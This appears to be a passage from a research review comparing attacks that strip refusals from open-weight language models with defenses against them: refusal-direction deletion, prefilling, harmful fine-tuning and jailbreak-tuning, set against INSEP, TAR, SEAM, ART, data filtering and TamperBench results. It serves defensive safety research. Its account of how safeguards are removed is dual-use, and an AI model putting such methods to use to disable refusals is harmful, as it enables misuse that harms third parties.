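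Truong measured a refusal score, which is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. Deleting the direction lowered the score of the undefended Gemma 2 9B from 7.1 to −16.0, but that of the defended version only from 7.2 to −1.3. However, the defense also cut the model's accuracy on grade-school math from 56.2% to 33.6%. The Llama result is less informative because the attacked model remained inclined to refuse even without the defense, scoring 5.7, compared with 7.8 with it. Muhamed and colleagues made undefended Llama 3 8B comply with most harmful requests, so Truong's version of the attack may have been weak. *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, a version of the work presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports the same gains but names the model as Llama 3.1 8B.

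### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, a method from Brugere and colleagues, shrinks the difference that the attacker measures between harmful and harmless requests, instead of adding a false difference as decoys do. The attacker's estimate then contains little information about refusal.

To measure this difference, they project every activation onto the difference-in-means direction and calculate

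separability = (m_H − m_S)² / (v_H + v_S)

where m_H and m_S are the mean projections for harmful and harmless requests, and v_H and v_S are their variances. Suppose the means are 5 and 0 and both variances are 1. Separability is then 25/2 = 12.5. If training moves the means to 1 and 0 and raises both variances to 4, it falls to 1/8 = 0.125, and the two groups overlap heavily. A model can't lower the index by shrinking all its activations, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

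INSEP trains a low-rank adapter to reduce this index. At each step, it takes 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, selects the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and adjusts the adapter to make the two groups overlap more. It recomputes the direction every time, as an attacker could. Other parts of the loss preserve the model's existing refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and train it to refuse even after a compliant opening.

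In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the gap between the means for harmful and harmless requests from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the typical spread within each group from 0.39 to 1.33. Separability therefore fell from about 15 to less than 0.01. A score along the attacker's direction could then distinguish the two groups no better than chance.

However, another linear direction still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Deleting it gave an average harm score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 when Brugere and colleagues did the same to the undefended model. So a direction can reveal whether a request is harmful without controlling whether the defended model refuses it.

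It isn't clear what controls refusal after this training. Refusal might depend on several mechanisms, in which case INSEP would have produced redundancy as a side effect. It might equally depend on one other direction that the difference in means misses. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches the defended model for directions by their effect on its answers. Such a test could help distinguish these cases. A search of this kind partly succeeded against fail-closed alignment.

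An attacker can do better against INSEP with a simpler adaptation, because the standard version protects only the last token of the prompt. When the attacker searched the last five tokens, the worst harm score for Llama 3.2 1B rose from about 0.15 to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps.

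### Seven defenses under five attacks

Earlier studies of these defenses generally tested only a few models against one attack that deletes directions. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defenses under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defense three times per model and ran three of the attacks three times on each resulting model.

Four of the five attacks edit the model's weights. One deletes the difference-in-means direction, another deletes it but adds back the average harmless component, a third deletes a collection of local directions, and a fourth runs Heretic's automatic search. The fifth attack is prefilling.

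Brugere and colleagues also scored three kinds of failure that can make a model look safe. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text. Directness is the share that genuinely try to answer the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They combined these with harm and MMLU accuracy:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

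With refusal aliases, Gemma 2 2B had an average harm score of just 0.007. But only 17% of its answers were direct, and it kept about half its MMLU accuracy, so its composite score was 0.08.

The table gives averages over the models. The last column uses each defense's worst harm score on each model, which is closer to what an attacker who can choose among methods would achieve.

| Defense | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
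|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Booster, a defense against harmful fine-tuning, was included in case its protection carried over. The averages for refusal aliases cover seven models because the method did not fit the architecture of the eighth. Aliases would rank second on harm alone, but they rank last on the composite score under the average attack because they often made the models incoherent or evasive.

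Of the defenses compared, the two closest to redundancy train a model to keep refusing after it loses a direction. Abliteration-resistant tuning came third under the average attack and second under the worst one. ReFAT scored below the undefended models under the average attack and slightly above them under the worst. The comparison used reimplementations of both and left out DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment, so it provides little evidence about models trained to keep refusing after losing several directions at once. It also left out decoys, because the paper on them came out after the evaluation had run.

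INSEP had an advantage because the attackers drew their requests from largely the same public collections that INSEP used for training. When an attacker used a separate collection on Llama 3.2 1B, the harm score was still 0.03, compared with 0.49 for the undefended model. This check covered only one small model.

The published default settings also disadvantaged some of the competing methods. On Qwen2.5 7B, Brugere and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of five methods to find better settings. The composite score of the best circuit-breaker version rose from 0.46 to 0.76, and that of the best version with aliases rose from 0.42 to 0.74. INSEP's three leading versions scored between 0.81 and 0.95. ReFAT reached only 0.40, so poor settings don't seem to explain its low rank on that model.

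More than half of INSEP's improvement on Qwen2.5 7B came from ordinary training on refusals and harmless answers, including refusals after compliant openings, rather than from concealment. The undefended model scored 0.47. Training with only the parts of the loss that don't use separability raised this to 0.69, and the full method reached 0.88.

### Does concealment raise the cost of tampering?

An obvious objection to concealment is that it works only until the attacker adapts. Muhamed and colleagues accept that a defender should assume the attacker knows the method, and their own adaptive attack shows that adapting can take little work. The attack needs no training, and once someone has written it, running it needs no expertise. All eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. The developer of a public tool could add the extra rounds in an update, giving all its users an adaptive attack.

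Muhamed and colleagues reply that decoys make removing refusals harder but don't guarantee protection. Most people who strip refusals run a public tool without studying how it works. One such tool is Heretic, whose own page reported more than 3,000 community-made models by May 2026, according to *Bait-and-Recover*. Decoys cut Heretic's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18.0%. If 10a Labs is right that the number of new uncensored models rose sharply once removing refusals took a single command, a defense that stops the command from working could prevent many of them.

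Concealing the refusal direction may not protect a popular model for long, because one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the modified copy with everyone else. In that case, concealment delays the first such copy but does little to reduce the number of people who eventually use one.

The loss of quality is a more lasting drawback, because it affects everyone who downloads the stripped copy. By its most successful round, the adaptive attack had lowered the MT-Bench score of the model with eight groups of decoys from 7.7 to 6.2. On the undefended model, a single deletion succeeded more often and lowered the score only from 7.9 to 7.5. A better method of estimating the direction might avoid much of this damage, though, and no experiment has established how much is unavoidable.

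Fine-tuning limits all these gains, because an attacker who can't find the refusal direction can fine-tune the model instead. When Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps, the harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it, and none of the other defenses did much better. Concealing the direction can therefore raise the price of tampering from a few dollars to roughly the price of fine-tuning, but no higher unless the developer also makes fine-tuning harder.

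## Defenses against fine-tuning, tested by removing a direction

Concealing the refusal direction helps only until the attacker turns to fine-tuning, so several research groups have tried to make fine-tuning harder. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts fifteen such defenses into two groups. Some, notably TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), try to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. Others try to make it ruin the model, as SEAM does with its "self-destructive" models. Their developers tested TAR and SEAM against many fine-tuning attacks but not against an attacker who deletes the refusal direction.

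### TAR rehearses the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR. During training, they repeatedly simulate a short fine-tuning attack, measure how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjust the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. The training minimizes

λ₁ E[L_TR(θ + δ)] + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

where θ is the original weights, δ is the change that a simulated attack makes to them, and E is an average over different attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked model is harmful. L_retain is high when the original model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or when its residual stream drifts from its earlier values. An exact gradient would have to account for how δ depends on θ through dozens of training steps. TAR avoids this by treating δ as a constant: it calculates the gradient at θ + δ and applies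 it to θ.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible protected better against the recovery of hazardous knowledge. For refusals, they used direct preference optimization, so that the attacked model would still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

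TAR was much better at keeping knowledge suppressed than at preserving refusals. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% without a defense. With TAR, it averaged 35.2% across up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, while with four other defenses it recovered to more than 60%. But TAR lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. In the refusal experiment, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary chat model.

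### SEAM makes the attack backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with SEAM, which lets an attacker fine-tune the model but tries to make the result useless. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM minimizes

L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, and the second trains the model to refuse. The third is the cosine similarity between g_h, the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g_b, the gradient of the loss on ordinary answers. It is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers with step size η moves the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the loss on ordinary answers by about −η(g_h·g_b). If g_h = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.8, 0.6), that loss rises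 by about 0.8η, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary ones.

In Llama 2 7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples. The model remained safe under weak attacks, and its general score fell below 30% under the most aggressive one. The general scores did not collapse when they left out the cosine term, so that term seems to be the cause.

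An attacker could still look for a form of fine-tuning that preserves general ability. Wang and colleagues tried a few variations and left this possibility to future work. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), later research found that adaptive fine-tuning of this kind defeats tamper-resistance defenses as a class.

### Deleting the direction from defended models

An attacker who deletes the refusal direction never follows the gradient g_h, so there is no obvious reason SEAM's defense would stop the attack. TAR trains models to resist only fine-tuning attacks.

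Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated a difference-in-means direction at each layer and removed it from the weights of one layer at a time. They also tried prefilling the response with a fixed compliant opening. The table shows attack success rates from their main comparison, on three public sets of harmful requests.

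| Requests | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
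| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM offered very little protection against removal of the direction, and the edited model did not collapse. When Kuo and colleagues applied a single edit to all inputs, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. TAR did better on all three sets of requests, but it lowered the MMLU score to 47.4% before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. Everyone who downloads a TAR model gets this weaker performance, whether or not they want to tamper with it.

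TAR's advantage also varied between models. On BeaverTails, removing the direction from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 succeeded 76% of the time with TAR and 93% without it.

The success rates in the table overstate what one edited model would do. Kuo and colleagues tried three edit strengths at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, making 96 edited versions, and counted a request as a success if any of them answered it harmfully. For example, 96 versions that each answered a different 1% of the requests would score 96% together, although each would be nearly useless alone. An attacker can run many versions, but then has to sort through the answers. SEAM is weak even without this scoring, since a single edit chosen on separate requests still succeeded on 84% of AdvBench.

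The figures for TAR are also uncertain because two tables in the study give different results. The main comparison, shown above, gives success rates of 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. A separate table on the number of edits tried gives 68% and 77% for what should be the same search over 96 versions. Both tables give 26% on BeaverTails. The HarmBench discrepancy changes the conclusion, because 33% is barely above the 29% success rate without any attack, while 77% means that removing the direction defeats the defense most of the time.

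### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which Brugere and colleagues later included in their benchmark. ART has much the same structure as TAR but simulates removing the direction instead of fine-tuning. It tries the edit at each layer and selects the layer where the edit makes harmful answers most likely. It then calculates the weight change that would make those answers less likely in the edited model, and applies that change to the original weights. A second term in the loss trains the unedited model on acceptable answers.

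Kuo and colleagues summarize the improvement as 10 to 20 percentage points, but it varied more than that. In Gemma 3 1B, adding ART lowered the success of direction removal on BeaverTails from 80% to 64% with SEAM, from 76% to 55% with TAR, and from 93% to 49% with no other defense. When the attacker also used prefilling, adding ART lowered success by 8 points with SEAM, 10 with TAR, and 29 with no other defense.

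ART alone raised Gemma's refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. Adding it to SEAM raised them from 3% to 9%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%. Scores for the quality of ordinary answers changed by less than two points. The refusal tests used everyday instructions and did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

Another experiment compared direction removal with fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B. ART alone cut the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time with or without it. When ART was combined with TAR, direction removal succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%, which was the best overall result in the experiment but still poor.

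The same experiment casts more doubt on the earlier defenses. Direction removal succeeded 83% of the time against TAR on BeaverTails, compared with 26% in the main comparison. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and held-out requests, so TAR's apparent resistance may depend heavily on how one scores the answers. SEAM barely affected fine-tuning, which succeeded 73% of the time with one harmful example for every nine harmless ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SEAM had kept harmfulness below 10% with twice that share of harmful examples, but they used an older model, a different training set and a different judge.

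### Why surviving an expensive attack proves little

A model that resists fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to an attack that needs fewer resources, such as deleting the refusal direction. In principle, fine-tuning can reach any setting of the weights, including the one with the refusal direction removed. But TAR and SEAM only change where gradient descent leads from the released weights. They don't eliminate the nearby setting in which the model stops refusing, and an attacker who deletes the direction calculates that setting directly.

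A developer therefore has to test each kind of attack separately, including those that need little compute. Kuo and colleagues also conclude that these attacks work because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. They argue that robust safety for open-weight models will require eliminating that knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

Removing knowledge from a finished model has proved difficult, but a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats.

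To filter the data, they made a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. They then used a small classifier to check whether training documents containing at least two of the terms were hazardous. Most documents didn't need this check, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training stage.

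O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

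They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text like that they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with the post-training defenses in the study. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

Those 10,000 steps are inexpensive in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues' four attacks took about 17 hours on two data-center GPUs. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the larger obstacle, and note that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

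This obstacle is smaller where the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences but left out those from viruses, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it could be a more serious barrier for much larger models.

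### A challenge to the Deep Ignorance result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that the models' resistance came from the particular way their weights were scaled. An attention head multiplies vectors called queries by others called keys. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the products and the model's answers unchanged, but changes how fine-tuning proceeds.

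For example, suppose a model's output is q × k, with q = k = 1. When gradient descent adjusts both numbers, the output changes in proportion to k² + q² = 2. Rescaling to q = 2 and k = 0.5 leaves the output at 1, but it now changes in proportion to 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so the same fine-tuning step has more than twice the effect.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on the biology questions. The ordinary model reached 68.9% accuracy on the training questions, the filtered model reached 58.5%, and a rescaled version of the filtered model reached 69.3%. The ordinary model learned more slowly than the filtered one when it was rescaled in the opposite direction, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous documents.

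This is strong evidence that the number of fine-tuning steps doesn't reliably measure missing knowledge, but weaker evidence that filtering achieves nothing. On questions not used in training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary model 60.0%, though with only three runs each, this difference could be chance. Training on multiple-choice questions may also teach a model to answer them without giving it the knowledge to help with a real task. The analysis applies most directly to plain gradient descent, and O'Brien and colleagues' attack was far longer.

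### Finer filters and active suppression

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more thorough by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a mostly harmless document can contain a few informative sentences. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a leading method that removes knowledge after training.

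After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This result goes against the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

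In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model of about 1 billion parameters up to the unfiltered model's performance on such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training data, so recovery still takes little training for anyone who has the text.

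### What removing refusal gains when the knowledge is missing

Deleting the refusal direction changes whether a model answers, but gives it no new knowledge. Suppose an edit raises the share of hazardous questions the model answers from 2% to 98%. If its answers are right 60% of the time, the share of questions answered correctly rises from about 1% to 59%. If filtering has reduced that accuracy to 5%, the same edit raises the share only from 0.1% to about 5%. To get more correct answers, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which requires data as well as computation.

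Missing knowledge is therefore a backup defense that still works after an edit removes a model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues did not directly test the two defenses together, because their models had no chat training and so no trained refusals to remove.

An attacker can also supply knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breakers made the models worse at using such passages, but no defense in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage. In some cases this matters less, because an attacker who has found the right document can read it without a model's help.

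The larger limitation of data filtering is that many harms don't depend on rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise scientific facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training data, from general tendencies such as toxicity or readiness to comply with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Removing technical documents would not stop a model from writing threats, propaganda or fraudulent emails, which mostly require ordinary language skills. Malicious code is a similar problem, because much of the knowledge it requires is also useful for legitimate programming.

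Training data may still affect how well refusals survive directional ablation. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), models whose early training combined filtering with rewritten text, tags and examples of refusals kept more of their refusals than other versions did. Filtering alone may not explain the difference.

Even for hazardous knowledge, developers have to decide which training data to filter out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defenses available, but notes that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that depends less on perfect labels. It deliberately makes hazardous knowledge compact by steering it into a chosen set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those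 weights before release. Earlier work found that this approach could tolerate missing half of the harmful examples, because the model tended to store the unlabeled ones in the same weights.

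## Twenty-one models under nine kinds of tampering

Developers usually test a defense against attacks they choose themselves, which makes defenses hard to compare. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is the broadest attempt so far to test many models against the same attacks. It covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. One of the five was trained with ReFAT, which trains refusal to withstand directional ablation, so the benchmark also tests whether that refusal survives fine-tuning. The ReFAT version did little better than the undefended model.

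### Claimed and tested durability

Outside testers often get much worse results for a defense than its developers did. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and an earlier defense, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a defended Llama 2 7B still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

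In that experiment, the training examples always came in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same code, weights and data but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. Shuffling alone could make the defense fail, and TAR as well. Results also changed sharply with a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly different settings, or a small change to the prompt format. All of these were fine-tuning attacks, which both defenses were supposed to resist.

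Tamirisa and colleagues made more modest claims for TAR in the published paper than in the 2024 preprint. The published abstract claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas the preprint claimed resistance to as many as 5,000, according to Qi and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result outside testers have found is resistance to several hundred training steps. Part of the gap comes from the difference in units, because each step usually processes a batch of examples. With batches of 32, training on 10,000 examples takes only about 313 steps. TAR's original claim was in steps, however, so the difference in units can't explain the gap in that case.

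Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before releasing it.

### Forty attempts and a limit on lost capability

Eight of TamperBench's nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two train on ordinary harmful examples, one by changing all the weights and the other by adding an adapter. A third uses harmful examples in French. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which puts harmful requests in a fixed framing so that the model learns to comply with requests framed that way. Two use only harmless text, to imitate developers who weaken a model's safety by accident. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes vectors that it adds to the prompt.

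Hossain and colleagues try 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack on each model, using earlier results to choose later configurations. They discard any that lower the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% relative to the untampered model, then keep the remaining one with the highest harmfulness score. A model's worst case is its highest harmfulness score across the nine attacks.

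The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own judge. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is. A model that answers 90% of requests, with an average rating of 0.85 for those answers, would score 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77, which is lower than the share of requests it answers.

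The results for Qwen3 8B show why the capability limit is necessary. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and chose the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged is unlikely to give much practical help, even if the judge finds its answers convincing.

The limit is only approximate. Hossain and colleagues measure accuracy on 140 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a score near 59%. They also use MMLU-Pro as a proxy for all other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, math and coding fell too in at least 79% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow this pattern, so MMLU-Pro may be a poor guide to whether a tampered model can still help with biological weapons.

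### Results for undefended models

The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. In a few additional tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were similarly vulnerable. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe attack. Fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to raise harmfulness, but by less.

Qwen3 8B partly resisted direction removal but not fine-tuning. In Winninger's experiments, deleting one direction made it answer only 20% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised its score above 0.74 and left most of its capability intact.

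Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had opposite effects in two model families. The table shows average harmfulness across the malicious attacks, as scored by a small Gemma model trained to imitate the main judge.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
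| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the post-trained Qwen models refused more often than the base models, and their harmful answers were less specific and convincing. The post-trained and base Llama models refused at similar rates, but the post-trained ones gave better answers. Some of these differences have little to do with safety. When Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from the untampered Llama base model with 1 billion parameters, nine continued the text of the request instead of answering it. A model that can't follow instructions gets a low harmfulness score even if nobody has trained it to refuse, and post-training makes it more useful for any purpose, including a harmful one.

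### Defended versions of Llama 3 8B

The five defended versions were trained with ReFAT, TAR, latent adversarial training, circuit breakers, and Triplet, which extends circuit breakers by grouping a model's representations of harmful requests together. Hossain and colleagues used weights that each defense's developers had released, so the doubts about reimplementation that complicate Brugere and colleagues' ReFAT results don't apply here.

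After tampering, the ReFAT version refused roughly 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Its worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74, as was every other model's. So training a model to refuse without its refusal direction gave it almost no protection against fine-tuning.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning on harmful answers penalizes every refusal, whichever mechanism produced it, and continues until the model complies, whereas deleting a direction targets a particular mechanism. ReFAT is a weak test of redundancy because its training removes only one direction at a time, and TamperBench does not include fail-closed alignment. Still, the same reasoning applies to a model with ten backup mechanisms. Overcoming them might take more training, but there is no obvious reason they would stop it.

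TAR did better, but it made the model much less accurate. It lowered the harmfulness score by only 0.12, and its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The prompt required the letter of an option, which the TAR version failed to give in 22% of its answers. When a language model graded the answers instead, accuracy rose only to 0.24, so most of the loss was not due to answer format.

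The benefit of TAR looks larger by other measures. The Gemma judge gave the TAR model an average score of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model, and the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests after tampering. That refusal rate must be an average over several attacks, because a model that refused 38% of requests could score at most 0.62, well below TAR's worst-case score. An attacker would probably succeed against TAR by trying every method, but might fail with only one. The capability limit is lenient for TAR because it compares the tampered model with a TAR model that has already lost more than half its accuracy.

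A separate test found the same weakness. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and measured them every 100 steps. At each point they calculated

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

where safety is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology and capability is average accuracy on three general benchmarks. They then took the area under this curve. A model that stays safe for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

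TAR came last, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability only 0.144. Random guessing on four-choice questions would give an error rate of 0.75, so the TAR model did worse than chance, presumably because it often gave no valid answer. Latent adversarial training scored 0.321, circuit breakers 0.297, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B 0.316. With only 100 questions per benchmark, these three are too close to rank. The measure would also penalize a defense like SEAM, which deliberately makes a model collapse when someone tampers with it.

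### How a stronger attack changed the ranking

Triplet's results depended heavily on how much harmful data the attacker used. Hossain and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 2026 workshop version that Triplet was often the most robust defense and the one that best preserved capability. In an early version of the benchmark, it lowered average harmfulness across the malicious attacks by 0.25. That version used 64 examples for ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and its jailbreak-tuning data was 98% harmless because the attack's designers meant it to get past a provider's filters.

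An attacker who holds the weights has no filter to evade, so the current version uses 1,350 examples, all harmful, in each of these attacks and allows up to 1,024 training steps. Triplet now averages 0.70 under the Gemma judge, and the undefended model averages 0.76. The two sets of results may come from different judges, but most of Triplet's advantage seems to have disappeared when the attacker used more harmful data.

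Hossain and colleagues also tested a deliberately weak attack of 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. At the benchmark's usual batch size of 16, this attack uses 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. They tried 30 settings each for Booster and a simplified form of TAR. Some of the tuned defenses reduced harmfulness under this attack.

This is evidence that a defense can make tampering harder without preventing it. However, the experiment favored the defender, because Hossain and colleagues tuned the defenses against one fixed attack. They had chosen the attack's settings on the undefended model, so the attacker never adapted to the defenses. A low score may also reflect damage to the model, since two other defenses in the study, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 0.4 to about 0.08 before any tampering.

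The extra data and computation are only a small obstacle for a deliberate attacker. Going from 20 harmful examples to 1,350 is a large relative increase, but research datasets already contain that many. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their attack on prompt vectors takes seven or eight times as long as one fine-tuning run, and in an earlier version it took about three hours on a data-center GPU. If that still holds, one fine-tuning run takes about 25 minutes and a search over 40 runs takes about 16 hours. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

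A defense that withstands only weak attacks could still help a developer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and doesn't notice a few harmful examples in the data. Qi and colleagues separate this average case from the worst case, in which a defense has to stop any attacker. They suggest that developers state their claims as narrowly as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a language model would cover only specified attacks, with a specified amount of harmful data and number of steps.

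### What the benchmark leaves out

Hossain and colleagues mention directional ablation as a form of tampering, but they did not include it in the nine attacks they ran. Only one of the nine, which optimizes prompt vectors, targets internal representations. They ran it with a single configuration because it takes a lot of compute. In an early version of the study, it had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

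*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that research on tamper resistance focuses too narrowly on fine-tuning. The benchmark leaves out directional ablation. This can't make the undefended models look worse than they are, since adding an attack can only raise a worst-case score. But it could distort the comparison between defenses, because ReFAT's developers designed it to withstand directional ablation, while TAR's developers designed it to withstand fine-tuning, which makes up most of the benchmark.

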